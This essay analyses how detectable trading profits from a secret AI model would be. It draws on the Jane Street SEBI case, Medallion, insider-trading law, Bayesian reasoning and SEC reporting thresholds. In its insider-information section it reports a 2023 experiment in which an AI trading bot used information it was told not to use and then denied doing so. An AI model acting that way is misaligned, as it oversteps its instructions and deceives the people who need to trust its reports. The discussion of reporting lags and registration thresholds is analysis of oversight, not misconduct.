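In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring some futures traders to keep their source code available for its staff and the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that the government might leak it. The CFTC proposed a version with more safeguards in 2016 and dropped the plan in 2020. It can still subpoena code during an investigation.

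A routine description of an extraordinary model would probably reveal no more than the general answers funds give their prime brokers. Even the code and full contents of a large neural network would not show in readable form why it predicted that a share would rise.

Investigators could learn more by testing the model on events that hadn't happened yet. If it predicted the direction of share prices correctly 55% of the time, about 2,500 independent predictions would produce a t-statistic of 5. A test on past prices would be less convincing, because the model's training data might have included the outcomes. No regulator appears to have run a test like this on a trader's model, and the result would not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

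Investigators keep most of what they learn confidential. US freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets from disclosure, and judges can keep commercially sensitive evidence out of public court files. A few officials could therefore know exactly how an AI company made its money while everyone else outside the company could only guess.

### How Jane Street's Indian profits came out

In February 2024, two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left Jane Street for the hedge fund firm Millennium. Jane Street sued them and Millennium on 12 April. In its *Amended Complaint* (2024), it accused them of taking a strategy that it had been developing since 2018 with a team that had grown from five people to about 25. The public version blacks out the market, the signals and the trades, but not Jane Street's statement that it had used machine learning to refine its trading rules.

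Jane Street had inferred from market activity what its former traders were doing. Its profits from the strategy had dropped soon after Schadewald started at Millennium, by 50% according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and a new trader had begun to place orders that resembled its own. Schadewald called the accusation impossible. He said the pair had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April, while Jane Street blamed them for more than $150 million in lost profits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) reports that the defendants' lawyers later argued that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results in the months after the two left. If they were right, Jane Street had misread a temporary fall in its own profits even though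 it knew the strategy well.

A hearing on 19 April accidentally revealed that the strategy involved options in India and had made $1 billion in 2023. The two sides settled in December on confidential terms, according to Claims Journal (2024).

By then the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, was examining Jane Street's trades. It had started in April because of two press reports about the lawsuit. In July it asked the National Stock Exchange to look for market abuse, in August it questioned the firm, and in November the exchange submitted its findings. In December SEBI noticed that certain traders were taking by far the largest risks on days when index options expired, and it set up a team to investigate further. In February 2025 the exchange warned Jane Street on SEBI's instructions. On 3 July 2025, about 15 months after the press reports, SEBI barred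 four of the firm's companies from Indian markets. This chronology comes from SEBI's order, which the National Stock Exchange of India reproduced in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

SEBI, India's securities regulator, first identified Jane Street's companies by the janestreet.com domain they gave when they opened their accounts. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the group made about 365 billion rupees ($4.3 billion) in India, according to Fortune (2025). The group made 433 billion rupees on index options and lost about 77 billion on shares and futures.

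### What the Indian regulator alleged

Once SEBI had identified Jane Street, it used the firm's profits to choose which days to examine. It ranked trading days by Jane Street's profit on options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian banks' shares. From the 30 most profitable days, it kept those on which options expired, then narrowed the list by studying the trades minute by minute. It added one day from an earlier review, bringing the total it examined in detail to 18. But SEBI wrote that "trading profits by themselves are certainly not an indication of any illegality", and based its case on the pattern of trades.

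Jane Street's most profitable day was 17 January 2024, when the index opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Its options profit that day was about $88 million, at about 83 rupees to the dollar.

| 17 January 2024 | Morning, until 11:47 | Rest of the day | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | Sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth | Lost 0.6 billion rupees |
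| Bank Nifty options | Built a bet on a fall, equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees of the index | Closed some of the bet and let the rest expire | Made 7.3 billion rupees |

SEBI's explanation rests on the difference in size between the two markets. Trading in Bank Nifty options that day was equivalent to 353 times the value of trading in the banks' shares, and 1.6 million traders took part, most of whom took the level of the index as given. Jane Street allegedly held up the index by buying the shares, which made it cheaper to bet on a fall. It then sold the shares, which pushed the index down and made those bets profitable.

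SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. On three other days, it accused Jane Street of making large trades in the last hour to shift the index's closing level, which determines what expiring options are worth. It found similar trading on three more days in May 2025, after the exchange's warning. SEBI calculated unlawful gains of 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million. It did not subtract Jane Street's losses on the shares, because it regarded them as part of the scheme.

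To estimate Jane Street's effect on prices, SEBI added up the difference in price between each of the firm's trades and the trade before it. For the morning of 17 January, this gave Jane Street an upward effect of about 49,000 index points and everyone else a downward effect of about the same size, when the index itself was only about 46,600. The calculation shows that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but not how far the index would have fallen without it.

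### Jane Street's defence and the case now

Jane Street denies manipulating the market. In a letter to staff in July 2025, it called SEBI's order "fundamentally mistaken" and its own trades "basic index arbitrage", according to Business Standard. When an index's options and shares imply different prices for the index, an index arbitrageur buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other. On this account, Jane Street bought bank shares because they were cheap compared with the options.

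The firm would also have had to sell those shares by the time the options expired, so the reversal alone doesn't prove bad intent. The relative sizes are harder to explain. The two sides of an arbitrage should roughly match, but Jane Street's options position was 7.3 times its purchases of shares and futures. In August 2024 the firm told SEBI that it made the share trades to manage its "delta", or overall exposure to moves in the index. SEBI dismissed this as a "bland" statement.

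Jane Street's lawyer also argued that the banks' shares sometimes rose while the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The firm says earlier reviews by the exchange and SEBI found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026).

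SEBI lifted the ban on 18 July 2025, after Jane Street had deposited the disputed money in an escrow account, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Its case before the Securities Appellate Tribunal relates to access to documents, including full order logs that name the other parties to its trades, and not to SEBI's order itself. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI's lawyer called the demands "absurd" and told the tribunal that Jane Street had still not replied to SEBI's order. He also complained that the firm had never clearly explained how it conducted its trades, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026).

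The tribunal heard the arguments and reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). It had not published a ruling by early December, and SEBI's investigation was still open. Jane Street also faces Indian tax demands on its derivatives profits, according to India Briefing's *Jane Street India Tax Dispute* (2026).

The 48.4 billion rupees of unlawful gains that SEBI alleges are about 11% of what Jane Street made on Indian index options between January 2023 and March 2025. Even if every allegation is true, SEBI's order doesn't explain the rest. Some of it may have come from the strategy in the lawsuit, whose signals are still blacked out, and the remainder from ordinary market making. The public knows which trades SEBI objects to, but after a lawsuit, a leak in court and more than two years of official inquiry, it still doesn't know how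 Jane Street made most of its profit.

### Medallion's unexplained returns

Outsiders have spent much longer trying to understand Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman estimates that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. It made more than $100 billion in trading gains.

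The Senate subcommittee that investigated Renaissance in 2014 could demand documents and question executives in public, and it published a detailed description of how the fund had arranged its trading. Deutsche Bank and Barclays held the shares in accounts under their own names, while Renaissance's computers directed the trades. Renaissance held options on the contents of these accounts for more than a year, then reported the gains as long-term, although the computers had often bought and sold the shares within a day. Long-term gains are taxed at a lower rate. Neither the subcommittee's description nor the later tax settlement revealed how the computers chose the shares.

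Renaissance also sued Millennium in 2003, after two Renaissance researchers moved there. The firms settled without making the signals public.

Outsiders know roughly what kind of fund Medallion is. Renaissance hired mathematicians, physicists and speech-recognition researchers, and its computers look for small, short-lived patterns in prices. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a former leader of the firm, as telling a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. This general explanation has satisfied most outsiders for decades. An AI company with similar returns would invite the equally simple explanation that it had built a very good model, which would nearly reveal its secret.

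### Inside information that reaches a model

American investigators would probably ask what information the model had before asking how capable it was. In *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden explain that to prove insider trading, the government must show that someone breached a duty, that the trade was based on the inside information, and that someone intended to deceive. They note that no reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model.

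An inference from public information does not meet this test, however accurate it is. Suppose the engineer's model had combined job advertisements, satellite pictures of car parks and customer reviews to estimate the clothing chain's sales to within 1%. The estimate would be worth as much as a leak of the real figures, but nobody would have broken a duty to produce it. Analysts have long been allowed to combine public facts with non-public ones that are individually unimportant, a principle known as the mosaic theory. Michael and colleagues warn that one of these facts may prove material on its own, and that a contract may forbid using one for trading.

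AI companies are particularly exposed to this problem because their customers give them confidential documents. For example, a bank might use a chatbot to edit a merger agreement. If the AI company's staff knowingly let a trading model read that agreement, they could be misappropriating the bank's information. Investigators would ask who approved the data, what those people knew, and whether anyone had checked the model's access, and wouldn't need to decide whether a model can intend to deceive. Courts disagree on whether the government must prove that the trader used the information or only that the trader knowingly had it. The SEC's rule requires only that the trader was aware of it.

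Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, a law-firm article, notes that the evidence could be hard to interpret. A model doesn't record which training documents influenced an answer, and it may keep using a pattern long after the secret information behind it is out of date. Investigators could still use the approach that worked against M-13. If the model's trades succeeded far more often in companies whose documents it was trained on than in similar companies, that would suggest a leak.

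Asking the model would be less reliable. Michael and colleagues cite a 2023 British experiment in which an AI trading bot ignored an instruction not to use certain information and then denied having used it.

Two recent cases suggest how the SEC might proceed. Matthew Panuwat, who worked for a small drug company, learned that Pfizer was about to acquire it, then bought options in another drug company whose shares were likely to rise on the news. A jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024. An AI lab employee who bet against competitors' shares before the lab launched an unannounced model might face a similar argument. In the other case, the SEC accused the market maker Virtu of letting its own traders see confidential data about customers' orders through a shared login. Virtu settled for $2.5 million in December 2025. The SEC could bring that case without proving that anyone traded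 on the data, because brokers and investment advisers must have reasonable safeguards. An AI company that trades only its own money is normally neither, so this duty wouldn't usually apply to it.

### What an observer could infer

Most observers would have neither the logs nor the power to demand them, so they would have to weigh the possible explanations against one another. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies how common each explanation is by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true.

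Suppose, using invented numbers, 1,000 accounts have been profitable enough for someone to flag them. 900 were lucky, 80 had inside information, 19 used a good but ordinary method, and one used an AI far better than any on the market. An observer learns that one account has done well in many unrelated markets, such as Brazilian shares, wheat and Japanese government bonds. Luck and inside information would rarely produce such a record. The observer then learns that the account belongs to an AI company.

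| Explanation | Accounts | Chance of winning across unrelated markets | Expected accounts that do | Chance the owner is an AI company | Expected accounts that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 900 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Inside information | 80 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Good ordinary method | 19 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.001 | 0.0095 |
| Unprecedented AI | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

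The chance that the account used the unprecedented AI is its share of each total:

after the wins: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 9.5 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

after the owner's identity as well: 0.45 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.0008 + 0.0095 + 0.45) ≈ 98%

For any particular account, the wins nearly rule out luck and inside information, but they barely distinguish the AI from a good quantitative fund. There are 19 such funds for each unprecedented AI, so a fund remains the better guess. The owner's identity is much stronger evidence for the AI, because it is 500 times as likely under that explanation as under any other. Even without the wins, it would raise the probability of the AI from 0.1% to about 33%.

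A larger profit would help much less. If the profit were large enough to be three times as likely under the AI explanation as under the others, the 7% would rise only to about 19%. A broker with the owner's name on file may therefore be better able to guess the right explanation than an analyst who knows only how much the account made.

The 98% depends heavily on the assumption that accounts with ordinary explanations almost never belong to AI companies. The next table changes the assumptions.

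| Changed assumption | Chance of an unprecedented AI |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 5% of the accounts with inside information belong to AI companies | 90% |
| The unprecedented AI is one account in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 | 80% |
| 5% of the accounts with a good ordinary method belong to AI companies | 49% |
| An AI is one account in 10,000, and 5% of those with a good ordinary method belong to AI companies | 9% |

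Large trading profits at an AI company might not come from a secret model. DeepSeek's founder already ran a quantitative hedge fund, so an outsider who found such profits there would have a good explanation that involved no secret model. The same would be true of an AI company that had hired a team from a trading firm. If AI companies commonly invested their spare cash through skilled traders, finding that one of them had made the profits would be much weaker evidence of a secret model.

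The example also treats the wins and the owner's identity as separate pieces of evidence. But an observer might look closely at an account because it belonged to an AI company, which would make them more likely to find an impressive run of wins by chance. Observers who watched every AI company's trades would need to allow for this, as they would when judging the best of 10,000 funds.

### What sets an AI company apart

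A fund that tells investors or regulators that it uses AI no longer attracts much attention, so a fund with an exceptional model could describe it honestly without standing out. Gesmer notes that much of the derivatives industry had adopted AI in some form by 2023, and that by 2025 prominent asset managers reported using AI agents throughout their businesses. Regulators have also learned to suspect exaggeration. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false or misleading statements about their use of AI.

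An AI company is harder to mistake for an ordinary fund once someone examines its internal operations. Its suppliers, auditors, investors and staff are best placed to do this.

Computing use may be a weak sign that an AI company is trading with its own model. Suppose the company has the model study 5,000 listed companies on each of 250 trading days, at $10 per company per day. This would cost $12.5 million a year, which would be hard to notice in a budget of several billion dollars. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using, but often not what for. Trading would be more noticeable if it took chips away from paying customers, or if the company trained a separate large model for it, because engineers whose projects were delayed would want to know why.

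The accounts are more revealing. A company that earned $3 billion from customers and $1 billion from trading would have to record both, and its auditors would check with its brokers that the investments existed. The board and major investors would also want to know the source of the trading income, since it would affect the company's value and potential losses. Auditors and investors usually have to keep what they learn confidential, and auditors can confirm that a profit is real without learning how the model produced it.

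Serious trading also leaves traces among a company's staff and suppliers. The company would need market data, fast connections to brokers or exchanges, and people who understood tax and risk. It might advertise for traders, or its employees might list the work on their professional profiles. Any of these would be normal at a hedge fund, but at a company that sells chatbots they would suggest an unannounced trading business.

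A few insiders who traded in their own accounts would leave almost none of these signs. Their profits would not pass through the company's books, and a few hundred questions to a model would be hard to notice among the millions that employees ask it. The best evidence would be the company's record of those questions, which its security staff could search if they had a reason to. A broker's file or a regulator's request for the account holder's details might give them one by identifying the trader's employer. Investigators could then ask the company for its logs and compare the time of each answer with the time of each trade.

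## Visibility at one million, one hundred million, one billion and ten billion dollars

An AI company that made $1 million from trading in a year would leave much less evidence than one that made $10 billion. The size of the individual gains also matters, because a trader can make the same profit through thousands of small gains or a few large ones, and different people notice each.

### How much trading a profit takes

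A trader's profit depends on how much they trade and how much they gain on each dollar traded:

profit = turnover × edge

An edge of 5 basis points, or 5 cents for every $100 bought or sold, is harder to earn than it sounds. In April 2026 the typical gap between buying and selling prices was 6.4 basis points for S&P 500 stocks and 21.4 for stocks in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, according to Virtu (2026). A trader who accepts the prices on offer pays half the gap on each trade. To keep 5 basis points, they would have to gain about 8 before costs on large-company stocks and 16 on small-company stocks, and more if their own orders moved the price.

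This table shows the turnover that each profit requires, assuming 250 trading days a year. The last column is calculated using the edge of the engineer who bought options for $20,000 and sold them for $60,000.

| Yearly profit | Turnover at 5 basis points | Turnover at 1% | Turnover at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2 billion ($8 million a day) | $100 million | $2 million |
| $100 million | $200 billion ($800 million a day) | $10 billion ($40 million a day) | $200 million |
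| $1 billion | $2 trillion ($8 billion a day) | $100 billion ($400 million a day) | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 trillion ($80 billion a day) | $1 trillion ($4 billion a day) | $20 billion |

Even $8 billion a day is a small part of the US stock market. Trading averaged $1.08 trillion a day in May 2026, according to the exchange operator MEMX's *Retail Active in AI Infrastructure; Growth in Zero-Day Options Volume* (2026). The brokerage firm Rosenblatt puts the daily average at a record $1.29 trillion for June (*US Securities Volumes*, 2026) and $934 billion for August, a quieter month. A trader with a turnover of $8 billion a day would be the buyer or seller in 0.6% to 0.9% of trading by value. Nobody would notice this in the market's total volume, but it is 400 times the daily level at which a trader must register with the SEC. At $80 billion a day, the trader would take part in 6%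 to 9% of all trading, and other large firms would probably notice a new trader.

Traders with a small edge have to register with the SEC as large traders long before they are rich. The monthly threshold is $200 million of trading. Someone who traded that much every month would trade $2.4 billion a year and earn about $1.2 million at a profit of 5 basis points, or $24 million at 1%. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public about raising the threshold fivefold. A trader at the new threshold would earn $6 million or $120 million a year at the same rates.

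The same calculation shows how large an edge a steady trader in US shares would need to stay below the monthly level. Someone making $100 million a year would need an edge above about 4%, and someone making $1 billion would need one above 42%. Almost everyone who makes that much from US shares should therefore already be on the SEC's list.

### The trade-off between volume and timing

A trader with a small edge needs enough volume to end up named on a register. One with a large edge needs less volume but has to catch large price moves. Shares seldom move far in a short time without news, so many of the best trades will come just before results or takeover bids, the periods that surveillance systems check for insider dealing. The trader may therefore look like an insider dealer.

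The engineer made $40,000 on one company's results. Making $1 million would take 25 trades as good as that one, which might trigger a few alerts if one account made them all. Making $100 million would take 2,500. SIFMA's *Research Quarterly* (2026) counts 5,541 listed companies in the US, which would publish about 22,000 sets of results a year if they all reported quarterly, so the engineer would have to trade on about one in nine. Making $1 billion would take 25,000 trades, more than the number of announcements in a year, so the engineer would have to place much larger bets. The firms selling the options would notice those bets, as they noticed SoftBank's.

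Knowing a company's results in advance is less useful than one might expect. SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) looked at the S&P 500 companies that had reported second-quarter results by the end of July 2026. Among those that beat forecasts for both sales and earnings, 104 shares rose over the next trading day and 106 fell. Someone who had stolen only those figures could have predicted the direction of the share prices no better than by chance. SIFMA thinks investors now care more about what companies say about their future.

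An AI that won most of its bets on companies' results would therefore have to predict both the results and how investors would react to them. Investigators who saw its record might suspect the trader of stealing whole reports, including the companies' forecasts, because a leak of the headline figures would not explain so many wins.

### Slow strategies and many markets

The trade-off is weaker for patient traders. Suppose an AI picks shares that rise by 2% after costs over the next 20 trading days, at any time of the quarter. It gains $2 for every $100 it invests and trades about $200 to do so, so its edge is about 1%. To make $100 million a year, it has to buy $5 billion of shares. Since it holds each one for 20 of the year's 250 trading days, its average portfolio is:

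$5 billion × 20 ÷ 250 = $400 million

A patient trader earning 25% without borrowing would need an average portfolio of $4 billion to make $1 billion, and $40 billion to make $10 billion. The trader would have to register with the SEC and publish its holdings on Form 13F, but neither would look strange. Its trades would not cluster before announcements, and several well-known hedge funds had higher returns in 2025. The trader would be visible mainly because of the size of its portfolio, which is not suspicious.

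Spreading trades across many markets also makes a profit harder to notice, because different rules and different firms cover futures, currencies, bonds and foreign shares. Markets Media reports that Tradeweb, an electronic platform best known for bonds and interest-rate swaps, handled about $3 trillion a day in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times the daily value of US share trading in May. Trading $8 billion a day would be less than 0.3% of Tradeweb's volume. However, the profit per dollar traded is usually much smaller in government bonds than in shares, so a trader would need more turnover to make the same profit.

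A trader that made $1 billion in equal parts from ten markets would look like a $100 million trader in each. Its accountants and auditors would see the whole sum, and a prime broker might see most of it if the trader used only one broker. No single market regulator would have a complete record.

### An established trading firm

The next three tables show who would probably notice each level of profit, depending on who earned it. They cover traders who act lawfully, trade mostly US shares and options, and have no disastrous losses. Entries marked R follow from a rule, those marked C rest on a known case, and those marked J are judgements.

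For an established firm, the figures are *extra* profit from a new AI.

| Extra yearly profit | Recorded by | Likely flagged by | How soon | Likely explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Exchanges and the audit trail (R) | Nobody (J) | Never (J) | No (J) |
| $100 million | Exchanges and the audit trail (R) | Dealers that keep losing to the firm (J) | Weeks (J) | No (J) |
| $1 billion | Exchanges and the audit trail (R), and lenders who see the firm's results (C) | Rivals, or a court during a lawsuit (C) | Years, if ever (C) | Only in outline (C) |
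| $10 billion | Exchanges and the audit trail (R), and lenders who see the firm's results (C) | The press (C) | Months (C) | Probably put down to busy markets (J) |

The $1 billion row rests on Jane Street's Indian options strategy, which became public only through the firm's lawsuit against its former traders.

At the largest firms, $1 billion can be less than two weeks' profit. Hudson River Trading made a net profit of $7.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hedgeweek. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* reports that Citadel Securities' revenue more than tripled from a year earlier in the same quarter, and its net income rose by over 250% to $3.3 billion. Both reports attribute the records to volatile markets. That may well be right, but reporters could have given the same explanation if a firm's profits had jumped because of a new AI.

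Jane Street's results are even harder to interpret because they include gains on early investments in the AI company Anthropic and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Doherty and colleagues quote an internal note from August 2026, in which a partner wrote that the firm had kept improving its short-term strategies and that this trading "seems more profitable than ever". Readers could not tell from the note what the improvements were.

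### An unknown new fund

| Yearly profit | Recorded by | Likely flagged by | How soon | Likely explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Its broker and the audit trail (R) | Nobody, unless it traded just before news (J) | Weeks, if it did (J) | No (J) |
| $100 million | Its broker and the audit trail, and usually the SEC's large-trader register (R) | Dealers and its prime broker (J) | Weeks to months (J) | No; it would look like a good quantitative fund (J) |
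| $1 billion | Its broker, the audit trail and the large-trader register, and usually Form PF (R) | Investors, rivals and the trade press (J) | Within a year (J) | Only the general strategy (J) |
| $10 billion | Its broker, the audit trail and the large-trader register, and usually Form PF (R) | The national press (C) | Months (C) | Yes for Situational Awareness (C), but doubtful for a secretive fund (J) |

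Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, is the best recent test of visibility at ten billion dollars. Its backers put in about $225 million in late 2024, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). The total on the fund's Form 13F rose from $0.25 billion at the end of that year to $13.68 billion in March 2026. These totals do not measure profit, because of how the form values options and because new money from investors could also have raised them.

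The fund's returns reached the press quickly. The financial news site Barchart, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a gain of about 270% in the first five months of 2026 and assets of more than $20 billion. A $20 billion fund with that return would have made about $15 billion if investors had added no money since January, and less if they had.

Goldman Sachs (2026) calculated that the average hedge fund gained 7.0% in the first half of the year, well above the ten-year average of 4.1%. Situational Awareness therefore earned an extraordinary return with a fairly ordinary strategy. The bank attributed nearly 85% of the outperformance of one large group of stock-picking funds over the past few years to the AI boom.

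Reporters also covered Aschenbrenner's connections to AI companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, wrote about his wedding to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic was also one of the fund's largest holdings, according to Barchart. A fund without a famous founder would probably have received less coverage for the same returns.

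It isn't clear that the profits alone would have led to an official inquiry. Reuters reporters Sen and Shetti found that the SEC was interested in the trades that had led to margin calls, an interest that has little to do with how the fund chose its shares.

### An AI company trading in its own name

No AI company is publicly known to have made large trading profits with an unreleased model, so nearly all the entries about who would notice are judgements.

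| Yearly profit | Recorded by | Likely flagged by | How soon | Likely explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Its broker, under the company's name (R) | Nobody (J) | Never (J) | No (J) |
| $100 million | Its broker, and usually the SEC's large-trader register (R) | Its broker, then its auditors (J) | Weeks for the broker, up to a year for the auditors (J) | A few people might guess (J) |
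| $1 billion | Its broker and the large-trader register, and Form 13F if it holds enough shares at a month-end (R) | Auditors and investors, then probably the press (J) | Several months to two years (J) | Many would guess, but few could confirm it (J) |
| $10 billion | Its broker and the large-trader register, and Form 13F if it holds enough shares at a month-end (R) | Lenders, other trading firms and the press (J) | Months (J) | Most would guess, but proof would need the company's records (J) |

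Suppose the company has $5 billion in the bank and earns 4% interest, or $200 million a year. An extra $1 million from trading would be too small to notice in that total. An extra $100 million would raise investment income by half, which the company's finance staff and auditors would have to account for but outsiders might not see. An extra $1 billion would be five times the interest, so any investor who read the accounts would ask where it came from.

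The broker may notice sooner, because turnover of $40 million a day would not match its record of a company that expected to trade only occasionally. Even if the broker accepted the company's explanation, its staff would know that an AI company was trading successfully on a large scale, which would be more revealing than the size of the profit.

At $10 billion, keeping the profit secret would depend on the company's trading staff and on everyone at its lenders and brokers who knew some of the details.

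A $1 million profit would be more conspicuous if a few employees made it trading for themselves than if a company made it, because the sum hardly matters to a company but is striking in an account with a $20,000 deposit.

### Whether profits could outrun the reports

Some of these reports are due so late that a trader could grow from $100 million to more than $10 billion before having to file the first one. Suppose a company starts trading at the beginning of January 2027 with $10 million and doubles it every month. It would pass $100 million in the fourth month, $1 billion in the seventh and $10 billion in the tenth. If it first held $100 million of US-listed shares at the end of April, its first Form 13F would not be due until 14 February 2028.

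These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. To double its capital in a month of 21 trading days, the company would have to grow it by about 3.3% a day. If it earned 5 basis points on each dollar traded, it would have to trade about 66 times its capital every day. With $10 billion, that would be $660 billion a day, or about 60% of US share trading in May 2026. It would run out of people to trade with long before then. If it earned 1% on each dollar traded, it would have to trade $33 billion a day, about 3% of the market, but few traders could keep earning that much on so much money.

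The SEC would have the company's name early. By the same calculation, the company would have to trade $33 million on its first day at an edge of 1%, or $660 million at 5 basis points. Both amounts are above the daily large-trader threshold, so the company would normally have to register within about ten days.

| Who learns something | What they learn | When | Capital by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker | The day's gains and losses | The first day | $10 million |
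| Regulators using the audit trail | Orders, under a customer number | A few days later | About $11 million |
| The SEC, from the large-trader form | The company's name and affiliates | Mid-January | About $14 million |
| A dealer that loses 2 basis points a trade to the company, 100 times a day | The company is good at predicting prices | Early February | About $22 million |
| Readers of Form 13F | Shares held on 31 December 2027 | Mid-February 2028 | More than $110 billion, on paper |

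Real traders have been slower. The hackers' group behind M-13 took more than two and a half years to turn $9 million into nearly $100 million, even with stolen results. Situational Awareness multiplied its investors' money by 5.39 in six months, doubling it about every two and a half months. A trader who started with $10 million in January 2027 and kept up that pace would pass $100 million in September but would not reach $1 billion until May 2028, three months after the first Form 13F.

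Even an established filer's holdings can change weeks before its reports show it. Situational Awareness's assets fell from $45 billion at the start of July 2026 to about $10 billion within weeks, according to *Aschenbrenner makes quick return after near-collapse of Situational Awareness*. Its list of holdings for 30 June was not due until 14 August, two weeks after it had sold most of those shares to Citadel. The fund then bought AI shares and options again before prices fell in October, but the public learned of this only in mid-November, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

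The broker has by far the best view of a fast-growing account. By the end of April 2027, the invented company's $10 million would have become $160 million, and the broker would know the owner's name and have a record of every trade. Its staff could reasonably suspect an unusual model about ten months before the public saw a list of the company's shares, but their duty to keep a client's affairs confidential would normally stop them from telling anyone else.
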